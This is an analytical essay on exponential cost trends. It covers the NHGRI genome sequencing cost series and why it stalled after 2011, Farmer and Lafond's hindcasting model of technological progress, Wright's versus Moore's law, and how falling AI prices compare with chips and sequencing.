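The halving times below are calculated from the full NHGRI table in Felsenfeld and Wetterstrand. From October 2007 to July 2011, for example, the cost fell 681-fold in 45 months, so it halved every 4.8 months on average (45 × ln 2 / ln 681).

| Period | Cost at start | Cost at end | Fall per year | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2001 – October 2007 | $95,263,072 | $7,147,571 | 1.5-fold | 19.5 months |
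| October 2007 – July 2011 | $7,147,571 | $10,497 | 5.7-fold | 4.8 months |
| January 2012 – April 2015 | $7,666 | $4,211 | 1.2-fold | 45 months |
| October 2015 – May 2022 | $1,245 | $525 | 1.1-fold | 63 months |
| NHGRI's Moore's law line | | | 1.4-fold | 24 months |

In the first year of the burst the cost fell 21-fold, a logarithmic rate nearly nine times that of Moore's law. (DataHub's copy of the series, which gave a peak of about five times, has $750,000 for October 2008. NHGRI's table has that figure for July and $342,502 for October.)

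The switch from Sanger sequencing to a new method accounts for surprisingly little of the rapid fall in cost. The cost fell 5.3-fold between October 2007, the last quarter of Sanger data, and April 2008, then another 129-fold over the next three years as the centres moved from one version of the new machines to the next. Core Genomics' *What is happening to the price of sequencing?* (2013), a blog post by the head of a sequencing laboratory, describes repeated upgrades to the machines of Solexa, a company that Illumina had bought. He attributes the savings to real technical improvements, though he says some of the upgrades were painful.

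The graph also makes the start of the burst look more sudden than it was. The new machines arrived in 2006 and 2007, but NHGRI left them out of the series until January 2008. Sequencing James Watson's genome cost an estimated $1 million in 2007, when the official figure was still above $7 million. The rise in coverage, however, makes the burst look smaller than it was. A raw base became about 3,400 times cheaper during the burst, five times the improvement in the cost of a genome, because each genome now required five times as many bases.

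Progress began to slow before the burst ended. The cost halved every 3.8 months until April 2010, then every 9.5 months until July 2011. Between April and October 2012 it rose 12%, from $5,901 to $6,618. The geneticist Neil Hall drew attention to this in a 2013 article, *After the Gold Rush*. As quoted by Core Genomics, he compared his colleagues to "real-estate agents working in a housing boom" and complained that cheap data had given them little incentive to think.

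The rise itself was not strong evidence of a new trend, because the figures averaged reports from only three centres and jumped by 43% between January and October 2014 without starting one. But three years with almost no progress were hard to dismiss as noise.

Then, between April and July 2015, the cost fell from $4,211 to $1,363. Ending the third period in October 2015 instead of April shortens its halving time from 45 months to 17. From July 2011 to May 2022, the cost halved every 30 months on average, only a little slower than Moore's law. Progress after 2011 consisted of two long flat stretches with one large drop between them, and a forecaster who fitted a trend within either stretch would have missed the drop.

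### Why did the cost stop falling?

The simplest explanation is that the easy gains from the new method had run out. Reading more fragments at once reduces the cost of chemicals and machine time per base, but someone still has to prepare every sample. One reader of Core Genomics commented that his laboratory spent three to four times as much on preparation, mostly wages, as on sequencing. Halving the price of sequencing would have cut that laboratory's combined bill by only 10% to 12.5%. Programs on multi-core chips are limited in the same way, because extra cores speed up only the parts that can run in parallel. Large centres that sequence whole genomes spend relatively less on preparation, but their total costs still can't fall below what they spend on it.

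This explains why a halving every five months could not go on for long, but not why progress nearly stopped from 2012 to 2015. The drop in 2015 came from Illumina's HiSeq X Ten, a set of machines sold together. Wetterstrand and LoTempio write that its chemistry was largely unchanged. Illumina cut costs threefold mostly by running many instruments in parallel. Its machines also got faster later. According to Genetic Literacy Project's *This genome sequencing machine can decode a person's genetic code* (2022), the model Illumina introduced that year could sequence 20,000 genomes a year, compared with about 7,500 for its predecessor.

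Many people in the field blamed the stall on weak competition instead. Illumina's machines soon produced most of the centres' data, and at the start of 2013 NHGRI stopped collecting figures on the two rival systems. In *Time for New DNA Synthesis and Sequencing Cost Curves*, Carlson (2014) wrote that Illumina was "effectively setting prices for the entire industry" and called the lack of competition the main reason prices had flattened. He expected no substantial fall until a serious competitor threatened Illumina's market share. Illumina still had around 80% of the world market in 2022, according to the Genetic Literacy Project.

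Good circumstantial evidence supports this view. Core Genomics reports that costs rose in early 2013 when Illumina raised its prices. It also expresses doubt that Illumina would have released an earlier upgrade so quickly if a rival, Life Technologies, had not been promising a $1,000 genome. When Illumina announced a $1,000 genome on the HiSeq X in early 2014, it restricted the machine to human DNA. Carlson reports that, according to sources inside the company, this restriction was in the software. If so, the equipment could already have sequenced other DNA much more cheaply. NHGRI's estimate stayed between about $4,000 and $5,700 for more than a year after the announcement.

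Illumina's dominance alone can't explain the stall. The company was already the leading supplier during much of the period when sequencing costs fell fastest, and one of its own products brought the largest later drop. Even as the dominant supplier, it had to make new machines that could compete with its older ones, and it had reason to cut prices where that would create a new market, such as large studies of human genomes.

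Weak demand may have reduced that incentive elsewhere. If a company halves its price, its revenue falls unless customers buy at least twice as much. Biotech Marketer's *Neil Hall is Responsible for Rising NGS Prices* (2013), an industry blog post, claims that when Illumina doubled the output of its HiSeq machine, customers bought the same amount of sequencing for half the money. Core Genomics similarly describes laboratories struggling at first to fill their new machines. NHGRI's production figures are consistent with weak demand, as its centres' output nearly doubled in the year to January 2012 and then fell by 11% the next year. However, NHGRI also cut the centres' combined budget from $110 million in 2011 to $86 million in 2012, so they might have bought less whatever Illumina charged.

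The most important question is whether prices had stopped tracking production costs. Carlson renamed his own measure from "cost" to "price" in 2014. He explained that the distinction hardly mattered while sequencing was getting up to ten times cheaper in a year, but that it did matter when prices were changing slowly. What Illumina charges for chemicals is a cost to the laboratory that buys them, so if Illumina learns to make them more cheaply and keeps its price the same, the technology has improved but the NHGRI series stays flat.

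Productivity data support this. *DNA Synthesis and Sequencing Costs and Productivity for 2025* (synthesis.cc, 2025), Carlson's later update, counts the bases one person can sequence in a day and finds that the number has recently grown much faster than Moore's law. A machine can raise that number without lowering the price of a genome, so the finding does not prove that Illumina kept the savings. Testing this directly would require the company's production costs, but the NHGRI series contains only what customers spent.

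Technical limits probably ended the burst, while Illumina's pricing made the cost of sequencing fall more slowly after 2011 than it had to. If so, the plateau is weaker evidence than it looks that fast-improving technologies hit technical limits. It more strongly suggests that buyers stop seeing the benefits of progress when one company controls the supply.

### What a genome costs in 2026

Several companies now compete with Illumina on price, and their advertised figures are far below the last one in the NHGRI series.

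| Seller | Price per genome | What the price is |
|---|---|---|
| Illumina | $200 | List price on the NovaSeq X |
| Element Biosciences | $100 | Advertised for a machine due in the second half of 2026 |
| Ultima Genomics, February 2025 | $80 | Advertised price of the reads |
| Ultima Genomics, October 2026 | $60 | Advertised price after an upgrade |
| Human Longevity | $599 | Retail price of a clinical-grade genome |

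The prices for Illumina and Element come from San Diegomics' *Element Joins the High-Throughput Market with the VITARI Platform*. Ultima Genomics (2026) announced the $60 genome on October 20. The company's earlier $80 genome shows that such a price covers only the reads, not staff or the machine. Ultima Genomics (2025) based the $80 on a price of $0.24 per million reads, so it buys 333 million reads. At about 300 bases each, these cover a human genome about 33 times.

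The machine can cost more than the chemicals. Ultima's newer model starts at $850,000, or $283,000 a year when spread over three years, as NHGRI did. A laboratory would pay $283 per genome for the machine if it sequenced 1,000 genomes a year, but about $9 if it sequenced 30,000, which Carlson says even Ultima's previous model can do.

Low prices also depend on filling each run. Vilella, who writes a newsletter on the industry, lists an Illumina kit at $14,500 that reads 200 bases from each of 25 billion fragments. The kit can sequence about 55 genomes at roughly $260 each if the laboratory has that many samples ready. Illumina sells it mainly for other uses, but any large run must be full to reach its lowest price per sample.

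Human Longevity (2026) charges individuals $599, ten times Ultima's advertised figure. The two prices aren't directly comparable, because a clinical service has to meet higher standards than a research laboratory and has costs besides sequencing. Sboner, Mu and colleagues warned during the burst, in *The real cost of sequencing* (2011), that the falling cost of generating data left out much of what a project spends, including sample collection and data analysis.

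Cheaper genomes may also be less complete. Illumina (2025) reported that Ultima leaves out 4.2% of the genome when it measures accuracy. On the full benchmark, Illumina counted six times as many single-base errors on Ultima's machine as on its own. Illumina is a direct rival, so its claims deserve some suspicion, but the excluded regions matter to anyone comparing prices.

Illumina (2025) puts its own price per genome at $1,000 in 2015 and around $200 ten years later, which is a halving every 4.3 years. Ultima first advertised a $100 genome in May 2022 and offered one for $60 in October 2026, which is a halving about every six years. Adding Ultima's $60 to the end of the NHGRI graph would give a halving every 17 months since 2022, but the NHGRI figure includes wages, machines and overheads, while Ultima's price covers only the reads. The new competitors have undercut Illumina, as Carlson's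 argument would predict, but advertised prices are still falling much more slowly than Moore's law. Illumina's dominance was therefore probably not the only thing that kept prices from falling faster.

Another new method could change this. Biocompare's *Next Generation Sequencing Technology Update* describes a Roche system that converts DNA into a much larger molecule and reads it electrically as it passes through tiny pores on a sensor chip. The larger molecule should be easier to read. However, Roche's early publicity has emphasised speed as much as cost, and Illumina says that since 2024 its strategy has no longer centred on the cost per billion bases.

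### Why NHGRI drew Moore's law on the graph

NHGRI's Moore's law line starts at the actual cost of sequencing in September 2001 and halves every two years. By October 2015, the actual cost was about 600 times below the line. By May 2022, it was only about 150 times below, because sequencing costs had fallen more slowly than the line for more than six years.

When sequencing was improving fastest, the comparison with Moore's law was compelling. Physics Today's *IPF 2010* (2010) reports on a talk by an Illumina employee that left its writer "awestruck", even though he thought Moore's law had nothing to do with DNA. Its headline likened sequencing a genome in 2009 to using a computer in 1995.

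NHGRI presents the Moore's law line as a yardstick of good progress. The historian November thinks it also helped win over taxpayers and their representatives, and persuade them to wait for medical benefits that were years away. Congress rarely plans that far ahead, but falling costs gave the institute something to celebrate in the meantime. Americans already knew from their own computers that this kind of progress could change their lives.

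He supports this with an episode from 1959, before Moore's law existed. Robert Ledley, a dentist turned computer researcher, asked the National Institutes of Health, NHGRI's parent agency, to fund a computing centre that would work on sequencing, among other things. His proposal made grand promises about what computers would do for biology, and the agency quickly rejected it. Decades later the agency was making similar promises itself. November concludes that the audience had changed, because by then people had lived through the speed-up of computers.

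His account explains why the comparison worked, but it is weaker evidence of what NHGRI's staff intended. Wetterstrand, who compiled the cost data, and LoTempio describe the graph's fame as an unintended consequence of good record-keeping. Both accounts may be right, since the institute collected the costs for its own managers and only later showed them to the public next to a line for Moore's law.

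Other historians whom November cites criticise the choice of measure. Michael Fortun argued in 1999 that genomics had made speed a goal in itself because the Human Genome Project lacked a clear goal, and suggested renaming it "Projecting Speed Genomics". Hallam Stevens wrote in 2011 that anyone who takes the analogy with semiconductors seriously should look at how market forces were changing the way biologists work. Two years later, customers were arguing about Illumina's prices. NHGRI's accounts of the speed-up scarcely mention those market forces.

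## How reliable are exponential trends across many technologies?

In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) collected cost records for 66 technologies to test how well a technology's past rate of improvement predicts its later rate. The technologies include transistors and DNA sequencing, but also beer, polystyrene, electric ranges and crude oil. They used hindcasts, which means they forecast costs after a past date using only the data available by then, and compared the forecasts with the actual costs.

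They found that exponential trends are steady enough to forecast from if the forecast includes a margin of error. They also found that this margin grows predictably with time, but is very wide for the technologies that improve fastest.

### A random walk with drift

The usual way to extrapolate an exponential trend is to draw a straight line through the past data on a logarithmic scale and extend it. This treats every departure from the line as temporary. Suppose a product costs $100 and along the line its cost halves every year, to $50 and then $25. If the cost after one year is $60, the forecast for the next year is still $25, which assumes the cost will fall by more than half to return to the line.

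Farmer and Lafond start from the latest cost instead, so in this example they would forecast $30. Their model is

y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t)

Here y is the natural logarithm of the cost, μ is the drift (the average yearly change in y), and n(t) is a random shock for that year. The standard deviation of the shocks, K, is the technology's volatility. A drift of −0.10 means the technology's cost falls by about 10% a year.

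Shocks accumulate in this model because each year's cost is the starting point for the next. An invention that halves the cost this year leaves every later cost at half of what it would have been. Good and bad years partly cancel out, so the total effect grows more slowly than the number of years. The variances of independent shocks add up, so after t years the variance is K²t and the standard deviation is K√t, where K is the standard deviation of one year's shock. The uncertainty from shocks is therefore twice as large after four years as after one.

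The forecaster doesn't know the true drift either. An average of m yearly changes has a standard error of K/√m, and extending the trend for t years multiplies that error by t. Adding its variance, K²t²/m, to the variance from the shocks gives the approximate error of a forecast:

standard error ≈ K × √(t + t²/m)

In short forecasts, most of the error comes from the shocks rather than from not knowing the drift. The two sources contribute equally when the forecast covers as many years as the data, and in longer forecasts most of the error comes from not knowing the drift.

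The estimate of the drift depends only on the first and last costs in the record, because the costs in between cancel out in the sum of the yearly changes. One unusual year at either end can therefore distort the forecast.

### Thousands of forecasts about the past

In their main test, Farmer and Lafond estimated drift and volatility from six years of data at a time, which gives five yearly changes. They chose such a short window to maximize the number of forecasts rather than their quality. They moved the window along each technology's record and forecast every later year they could check, up to 20 years ahead, which produced 6,391 forecasts for 53 technologies.

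Raw errors can't be compared across technologies, because the price of memory chips can easily depart from its trend by 30% in a year, while an error of that size would be remarkable for beer. So Farmer and Lafond divided each error by the size that the formula gives for that technology and forecast length. If the model is right, the scaled errors should all follow the same distribution, whether they come from a two-year forecast for polystyrene or a fifteen-year forecast for memory chips. This is Student's t distribution, which resembles the normal bell curve but has thicker tails because the forecaster also has to estimate the volatility.

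The forecast errors grew with time about as fast as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were roughly twice as large as predicted, so a typical error was about 1.4 times the predicted size. Farmer and Lafond attribute the excess to autocorrelation, the tendency of fast years to follow fast years and slow years to follow slow ones, which makes them cancel out less than independent shocks would. They extended the model by carrying a proportion θ of each year's shock into the next. With θ at 0.63, the errors for all technologies and horizons fell close to a single curve. The remaining differences were no larger than those in artificial data they generated from the model.

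This is less impressive than it sounds, because Farmer and Lafond chose 0.63 to match the size of the errors. When they measured autocorrelation directly in the individual records, the average was about 0.25, and with that value the model failed the test of the error distribution. Still, one number did fit twenty horizons at once, which was not guaranteed. But 0.63 may also be compensating for other faults in the model, and Farmer and Lafond say they can't tell whether the model is correctly specified.

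Correcting for autocorrelation matters most for unlikely outcomes. A forecast of solar panel prices, based on 33 yearly changes with a drift of −0.10 and a volatility of 0.15, puts the chance that panels would cost more in 2030 than in 2013 at about 5%. Without the correction, the same forecast puts it at only about 1%.

Farmer and Lafond also tried longer windows, and the errors shrank roughly as they would if each technology's drift were constant. If drifts are fairly stable, a forecast for a technology with a long record needs little of the correction towards the class average that Kahneman and Tversky recommended. Farmer and Lafond make no such correction. They estimate each technology's drift only from its own record, and use the other technologies only to estimate how large the forecast errors tend to be.

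Technologies improved slightly more slowly than forecast at long horizons. For forecasts of up to 11 years, the bias was too small to distinguish from chance. There is some evidence that longer forecasts were too optimistic, but few records are long enough to test this.

### Transistors and sequencing five years ahead

The formula allows a comparison of five-year forecasts for transistors and sequencing. From Farmer and Lafond's estimates, the logarithm of a transistor's cost should fall by 5 × 0.50 = 2.5, which makes transistors e^2.5, or about 12, times cheaper. The standard error is 0.24 × √(5 + 25/37) = 0.57, so the range within one standard deviation is e^1.93 to e^3.07, or 7 to 22 times cheaper. For sequencing, the expected fall is 5 × 0.84 = 4.2, and the standard error is 0.83 × √(5 + 25/12) = 2.21.

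The table gives the same calculation for five technologies, ignoring autocorrelation. About two outcomes in three should fall within the range.

| Technology | Yearly changes (m) | Drift | Volatility | Times cheaper after five years | One-standard-deviation range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNA sequencing | 12 | −0.84 | 0.83 | 67 | 7 to 600 |
| Hard disk drives | 19 | −0.58 | 0.32 | 18 | 8 to 41 |
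| Transistors | 37 | −0.50 | 0.24 | 12 | 7 to 22 |
| Memory chips (DRAM) | 36 | −0.45 | 0.38 | 9 | 4 to 23 |
| Solar panels | 33 | −0.10 | 0.15 | 1.6 | 1.2 to 2.4 |

The central forecast for sequencing is more than five times that for transistors, but the low ends of their one-standard-deviation ranges are the same, so someone planning for a disappointing outcome would have had no reason to expect more from sequencing. At two standard deviations below the central forecast, a genome would cost about 25% more than at the start. Autocorrelation with θ = 0.63 would widen the one-standard-deviation ranges to 6–26 for transistors and roughly 4–1,200 for sequencing.

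Much of the uncertainty about sequencing comes from the year to October 2008, when the cost fell 21-fold. The natural logarithm of the cost fell by about 3 that year, compared with an average of 0.84, and this one change accounts for roughly two-thirds of the variance in the record. Without that year, the drift would be about −0.64 and the volatility about 0.47.

Twelve yearly changes are also too few to establish that sequencing has a faster underlying trend than transistors. The standard error of sequencing's drift is 0.83/√12, or 0.24. The two drifts differ by 0.34, only about 1.4 times the standard error of the difference.

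Farmer and Lafond's data on sequencing end in 2013, so later costs can be used to test their model's forecasts. NHGRI's estimate of the cost of sequencing a human genome fell from about $4,000 at the start of 2014 to $525 in May 2022, nearly an eightfold fall in a little over eight years. At the earlier average rate, it would have fallen about a thousandfold, so the central forecast was too low by a factor of more than a hundred. However, the rate of decline had varied so much in the past that this error was only about one and a half standard deviations, and the model implies that a shortfall at least that large should happen about one time in fifteen. A forecast that gave the full range would have been reasonable, but a range that wide would not have been much use to anyone planning a laboratory's budget.

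Transistors show the opposite weakness. Their cost has fallen so smoothly that, under the same formula, five years without any fall would be a miss of more than four standard deviations, with odds against it of over 10,000 to one, or about 1,000 to one with autocorrelation. Yet Patel and Ahmad estimate that TSMC's cost per transistor stopped falling around 2022. These odds exaggerate the surprise, because progress had been slowing for years and a forecaster would have revised the expected rate of improvement. Still, low volatility shows only that progress has been steady so far, not how much further engineers can shrink a transistor.

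### Why are faster technologies less predictable?

Among the 53 technologies that improved, the faster ones were also more volatile. Farmer and Lafond fitted a straight line to the relationship:

K ≈ 0.02 + 0.76 × rate of improvement

The rate of improvement is the drift without its minus sign. The line accounts for 87% of the differences in volatility. It gives a volatility of about 0.10 for a technology that improves at a rate of 0.10 a year, and 0.40 for one that improves at 0.50. Transistors had a volatility of 0.24, much lower than the line gives for their rate of improvement. DNA sequencing had a volatility of 0.83, compared with 0.66 on the line.

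Farmer and Lafond knew of no prior reason to expect this relationship. They suggest that investing in technology may involve a trade-off between risk and return, as in finance, or that fast improvement amplifies fluctuations. Part of the relationship may also result from short records. When a technology has only a dozen data points, one huge drop in cost raises both its drift and its volatility, as the sequencing figures show.

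When a technology improves quickly, a forecaster can be more confident that it will get cheaper but less confident about how much cheaper. On the fitted line, a technology that improves at 0.05 a year has a volatility of 0.058, so its cost rises in about one year in five. At 0.50 a year, the cost rises in about one year in ten.

The database of 66 technologies contains little evidence about how very rapid improvement usually goes. Only five of the technologies improved faster than 0.12 a year: sequencing, hard disks, transistors, memory chips and laser diodes. These five are not independent examples, since four are electronic hardware. Farmer and Lafond point out that hard disks depend on different physics from transistors, so their improvement is partly separate evidence, but also that the two are closely coupled because computers need both.

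### The technologies nobody cites

The typical technology in the database improved far more slowly than chips or sequencing. The median rate of improvement among all 66 technologies is about 6% a year. At that rate, a product's cost falls by a factor of about 1.35 in five years and halves in around 12.

Thirteen of the 66 technologies showed no statistically significant improvement. They include crude oil, petrol, corn, refined sugar, gas pipelines and nuclear electricity. The first commercial nuclear plant opened in 1956, and solar cells had their first practical use on a satellite in 1958. By 2013 the price of solar panels had fallen about 2,330-fold, while nuclear electricity had become two or three times more expensive. In 1958 neither had a cost record that would have let a forecaster predict this difference. Coal, which both were competing with, had no long-term price trend in 150 years.

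Chips and sequencing are therefore extreme cases. This matters little if forecasters already have good data on how fast a new technology is improving, but more when they predict how long the improvement will last. Technologies become famous for exponential improvement by sustaining it for a long time, so a list of famous ones makes long runs look more common than they are.

Farmer and Lafond's test has a milder form of this problem. They left the 13 technologies out of the hindcasts because they wanted to study technologies that improve, but they identified those using the complete records, including the years they then forecast. A forecaster at the time could not have known that crude oil would fail to get cheaper. The hindcasts therefore show how well trends continue among technologies that turned out to improve, which probably makes extrapolation look somewhat better than it would in real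 use. The results barely change when Farmer and Lafond remove half of the technologies at random, but that check can't show the effect of leaving out the ones that didn't improve.

They also had to use the data they could find. Of the 53 technologies, 39 are chemicals, plastics and metals, and many of those records come from a book that the Boston Consulting Group published in 1972. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017) used most of the same data in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* and warned of a strong sample bias, because the records come from examples in the literature on falling costs. Researchers have less reason to publish a cost curve for a product that failed.

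Many records are short, often only 15 or 20 years, and nearly all track only cost or price, so they miss improvements in quality, such as a better television picture. Some records use prices instead of costs, and the difference between the two also makes the sequencing plateau hard to interpret. Farmer and Lafond argue that these defects add noise, so forecasts from better data would be more accurate than theirs. That is plausible for measurement errors, but the argument doesn't extend to the choice of technologies, which may have made their forecasts look too good.

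### Forecasting from time or from production

Moore's law, in the general form that these studies use, makes cost depend on time alone. The main alternative makes it depend on experience. In 1936 Theodore Wright published a study of aircraft manufacturing which led to the rule now known as Wright's law: the cost of a unit falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. In logarithms,

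log cost = constant + ω × log cumulative production

For solar panels, Lafond and colleagues estimate ω at −0.38. Each doubling of cumulative production therefore multiplies the cost by 2^−0.38, or about 0.77, a 23% drop. The usual explanation is that manufacturers learn by doing.

*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) tested six rules of this sort by using earlier data to forecast the later, already known costs of 62 technologies. Wright's law made the best forecasts, and Moore's law was close behind. A rule based on annual production, which represents economies of scale instead of accumulated learning, did worse over short periods. A rule that combined time with cumulative production fitted past data well, but its forecast errors were so large and erratic that Nagy and colleagues dropped it from the comparison. Forecast errors differed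 about ten times as much between technologies as between rules, so choosing the right rule matters much less than how predictable the technology is.

The two laws perform similarly because production usually grows exponentially too, as the engineer Devendra Sahal pointed out in 1979. If the logarithm of cumulative production rises by r each year, Wright's law implies that the logarithm of cost changes by ω × r each year, which is Moore's law. In Lafond and colleagues' data for transistors, cumulative production grew at a rate of 0.58 a year and ω was −0.85, which gives a yearly change of −0.49, close to the drift of −0.50 measured directly from the costs.

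Lafond and colleagues then used the random-walk method to compare the two laws on 51 technologies, leaving out sequencing because they had no production data for it. Wright's law did only slightly better. They explain that cumulative production is a running total, which smooths out good and bad years, so it grows fairly steadily over time. For magnesium, the standard deviation of yearly logarithmic growth was 0.63 for output but only 0.21 for cumulative output.

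The hindcasts that gave Wright's law this slight lead used the actual later production figures. A real forecaster has to predict production as well, which can introduce large errors. *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion* (Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues, 2026) uses S-curves to forecast how much energy solar power will supply in 2050. Its 90% range runs from 18 to 290 petawatt-hours a year, a 16-fold difference. If the cumulative production of panels were uncertain by the same factor, the prices predicted by Wright's law would differ almost threefold, before adding any uncertainty about the law itself. For predicting a technology's cost in a given year under business as usual, Lafond and colleagues consider Moore's law simpler and almost as accurate.

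The choice between Wright's law and Moore's law matters a great deal when production growth speeds up or slows down. If cumulative transistor production had grown at half its actual rate, Wright's law predicts that the cost of a transistor would have halved every 2.8 years, while Moore's law predicts that it would still have halved every 1.4 years. A government that subsidises a technology to make it cheaper is assuming that Wright's law holds, and so is anyone who expects progress to slow when an industry stops expanding.

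The historical data provide little evidence on whether production or time better predicts falling costs. Nagy and colleagues say their database has too few cases in which production departed from exponential growth. Falling costs may also cause production to rise, because people buy more of a product when it gets cheaper. Lafond and colleagues cite studies with conflicting results. Alberth (2008) found that Wright's law performed vastly better than a time trend, while Magee and colleagues (2016) found that costs kept falling exponentially in fields where experience, measured by patents, had not grown exponentially.

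Even forecasters who accept Wright's law must decide whose production to count. *The structure of technological learning*, a study of electrolysers, which split water to make hydrogen, shows that the same rate of learning can produce materially different cost forecasts. The forecast depends on how far experience with one design or in one region lowers costs in others, and on which parts of a project benefit from that experience.

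### Later tests and rival models

Few published forecasting methods have been tested on held-out data. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review, started from thousands of articles and examined 327 in full. Only 25 met its standards, which included such a test. In several studies the review covers, other models did better than a plain exponential.

Sood and colleagues (2012) tested a "step and wait" model on 25 technologies, including batteries, printers and computer monitors. In this model, a technology stands still for a while and then jumps. When tested on the last five years of data, which had been held back, it made smaller errors than Moore's law or several kinds of S-curve. Such a model suits the cost of DNA sequencing after 2011. Zhang and colleagues had some success with models in which a technology's progress depends on that of its components. These predicted the height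 of concrete skyscrapers and the performance of airliners better than Moore's law or an S-curve.

These results are a reason to doubt that technology naturally improves along a smooth exponential, with pauses and jumps only as deviations. But they don't show that an exponential trend is a bad starting point. Zhang's models covered only a handful of technologies. Sood and colleagues published before Farmer and Lafond, so they did not compare step and wait with Farmer and Lafond's model, which starts from the latest cost and has a tested margin of error.

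Meng, Way and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, later compared forecasts based on Moore's and Wright's laws with experts' forecasts for six energy technologies, including solar panels, wind power and nuclear electricity. They generated the model forecasts from various past years and checked both sets against actual costs in 2019. The models' forecasts were closer than the experts', and their ranges included the actual costs more often. For 2030, the experts generally gave narrower ranges than the models did, which looks like overconfidence given the experts' record.

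Both the experts and the models underestimated progress in almost all of the technologies. Farmer and Lafond, by contrast, had found that costs fell slightly less than forecast at long horizons. Differences between the samples probably explain much of the disagreement. One of the researchers cautions in CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change* that they studied a single period and a set of energy technologies whose costs are correlated. One favourable decade for clean energy could make every method look too pessimistic. Both biases rest on so few independent cases that neither is a good reason to adjust the forecast for a new technology.

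## How does AI's pace compare with that of chips and sequencing?

By most measures of cost, AI is improving faster than chips ever did. Its lead over sequencing is less certain and depends on which years of sequencing we compare it with. AI has improved exponentially, but its record is much shorter than those of most technologies that Farmer and Lafond studied. Some measures track the cost of getting a fixed result from AI, much as NHGRI tracked the cost of a genome. Others track how difficult a task the best models can do, regardless of cost.

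### The price of a fixed score

The 13-fold yearly fall in price comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI progress. Roodman and Bye summarise Roodman's longer report, *The plunging price of thought* (2026). The researchers used five benchmarks covering mathematics, the hard sciences and games of skill such as chess. For each, they worked out the cheapest way to reach a given score at different dates over the past three years.

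One of the benchmarks, GPQA Diamond, is a PhD-level multiple-choice exam in physics, chemistry and biology. In January 2025, a model in OpenAI's o3 series scored 75% at an average cost of $0.30 per question. Less than 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for $0.0004 per question, a 725-fold drop. At the average rate of decline, 13-fold a year, the price would have fallen only about 47-fold in 18 months.

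Prices fall fastest just after a model first reaches a level of performance. Roodman and Bye found that the price of that level initially falls by 66% a quarter, or 75-fold a year, but two years later by only 32% a quarter, or 4.7-fold a year. They suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new level before competition and better technology bring the price down. Prices also fell faster for mathematics (16- to 19-fold a year) than for game-based puzzles (7- to 10-fold).

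This slowdown complicates the comparison with sequencing. NHGRI tracked the cost of one fixed product, a human genome, for more than twenty years, while Epoch's average includes new performance levels whose prices are still in their steep early decline. Once a level is two years old, its price halves every 5.4 months, more slowly than the cost of a genome fell during the burst of progress from 2007 to 2011.

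On the other hand, AI prices may have been falling quickly for longer than that burst lasted. Coarser evidence suggests that the 13-fold annual rate goes back to November 2021, when OpenAI fully released GPT-3. Over five years, that rate would compound to about twice the total fall in the cost of a genome between 2001 and 2022. But the price of any single level of performance may not have fallen that much, because the decline slows the longer that level has been available.

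Roodman and Bye warn that benchmarks are an imperfect guide to what AI costs in the market, and that their numbers "should not be read as exact". One of their readers, Nils Lehr, objected that AI companies sell at a loss, so part of the fall in price may come from investors' money rather than better technology. This is a fair concern about the level of prices, but subsidies can explain little of the trend. If companies charged their full costs three years ago and charge only half of them now, the subsidy would account for a twofold fall, compared with a measured fall of about 2,200-fold over three years.

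### Which years of sequencing?

Roodman and Bye give a period only for their comparison with electricity, but their factors of four for sequencing and six for computing suggest which periods they used for those. If these factors are also ratios of logarithmic rates, sequencing's rate would be 2.56 / 4 = 0.64 a year, close to the average of 0.59 over the whole NHGRI series from 2001 to 2022. Computing's rate would be 2.56 / 6 = 0.43 a year, a halving roughly every 19 months.

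The factor of four therefore seems to come from comparing a few years of AI with two decades of sequencing, including the long plateau. The table compares AI's rate of 2.56 with shorter periods in the NHGRI series.

| Stretch of the NHGRI series | Fall per year | Logarithmic rate per year | AI's rate divided by sequencing's |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2007 – October 2008 | 21-fold | 3.04 | 0.8 |
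| October 2007 – April 2010 | 8.9-fold | 2.19 | 1.2 |
| October 2007 – July 2011 | 5.7-fold | 1.74 | 1.5 |
| October 2007 – October 2012 | 4.0-fold | 1.40 | 1.8 |
| September 2001 – May 2022 | 1.8-fold | 0.59 | 4.4 |

Over periods about as long as AI's record, AI's lead shrinks to a factor of between 1.2 and 1.8. Epoch AI, in its description of Roodman's report, claims that AI prices are falling faster than DNA sequencing prices "ever fell". But sequencing costs fell faster in the first year of the burst than AI prices do on average. That year's figure exaggerates sequencing's speed because NHGRI was late to include the new machines. The 45 months to July 2011 are a safer comparison, and over that period AI's lead is a factor of about 1.5.

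Comparing sequencing's fastest years with the average over AI's whole measured record favours sequencing. But AI's record so far may turn out to be its fastest period too. That record is about as long as the sequencing burst was in 2011, when nobody could yet compare the burst with the slow decade that followed.

The same test makes less difference for chips. Their fastest long run was from 1959 to 1975, when the number of components on a chip doubled every year, a logarithmic rate of 0.69. AI's price is falling 3.7 times as fast. The two rates aren't independent, however, because AI runs on chips. If computing gets cheaper at a logarithmic rate of 0.43 a year and AI companies pass on the savings, that accounts for about a sixth of the fall in AI's price.

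### Other estimates of AI's price

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found slower declines. Using price data from Epoch AI and the testing company Artificial Analysis, it estimated that the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls 5- to 10-fold a year, a logarithmic rate of 1.6 to 2.3. The low end of that range is slightly slower than the sequencing burst, and the high end is about 1.3 times as fast.

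An economist's price index gives a much lower figure. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) collected 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 models, mostly per token (a small chunk of text that a model reads or writes). He estimated each model's capability from benchmark scores and calculated how prices changed from month to month at constant capability. Over 2025 and 2026, they fell at a logarithmic rate of 0.73 a year, halving about every 11 months.

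When Zhu instead followed the price of each model over time, as statistical agencies do for software, the rate was only 0.10. Most of the improvement reaches buyers through new models rather than price cuts on old ones. The price per completed task stopped falling because newer models use many more tokens, which cancelled out the lower price per token.

Epoch's 2.56 and Zhu's 0.73 probably differ partly because they measure different things. Epoch tracks the lowest price of reaching a given score, so one cheap new model can lower it. Zhu's index reflects prices across the market, where many sellers charge more than the cheapest one. A buyer who accepts last year's quality and is willing to switch models can save far more than either of Zhu's figures suggests, while one who always buys the newest model may save nothing.

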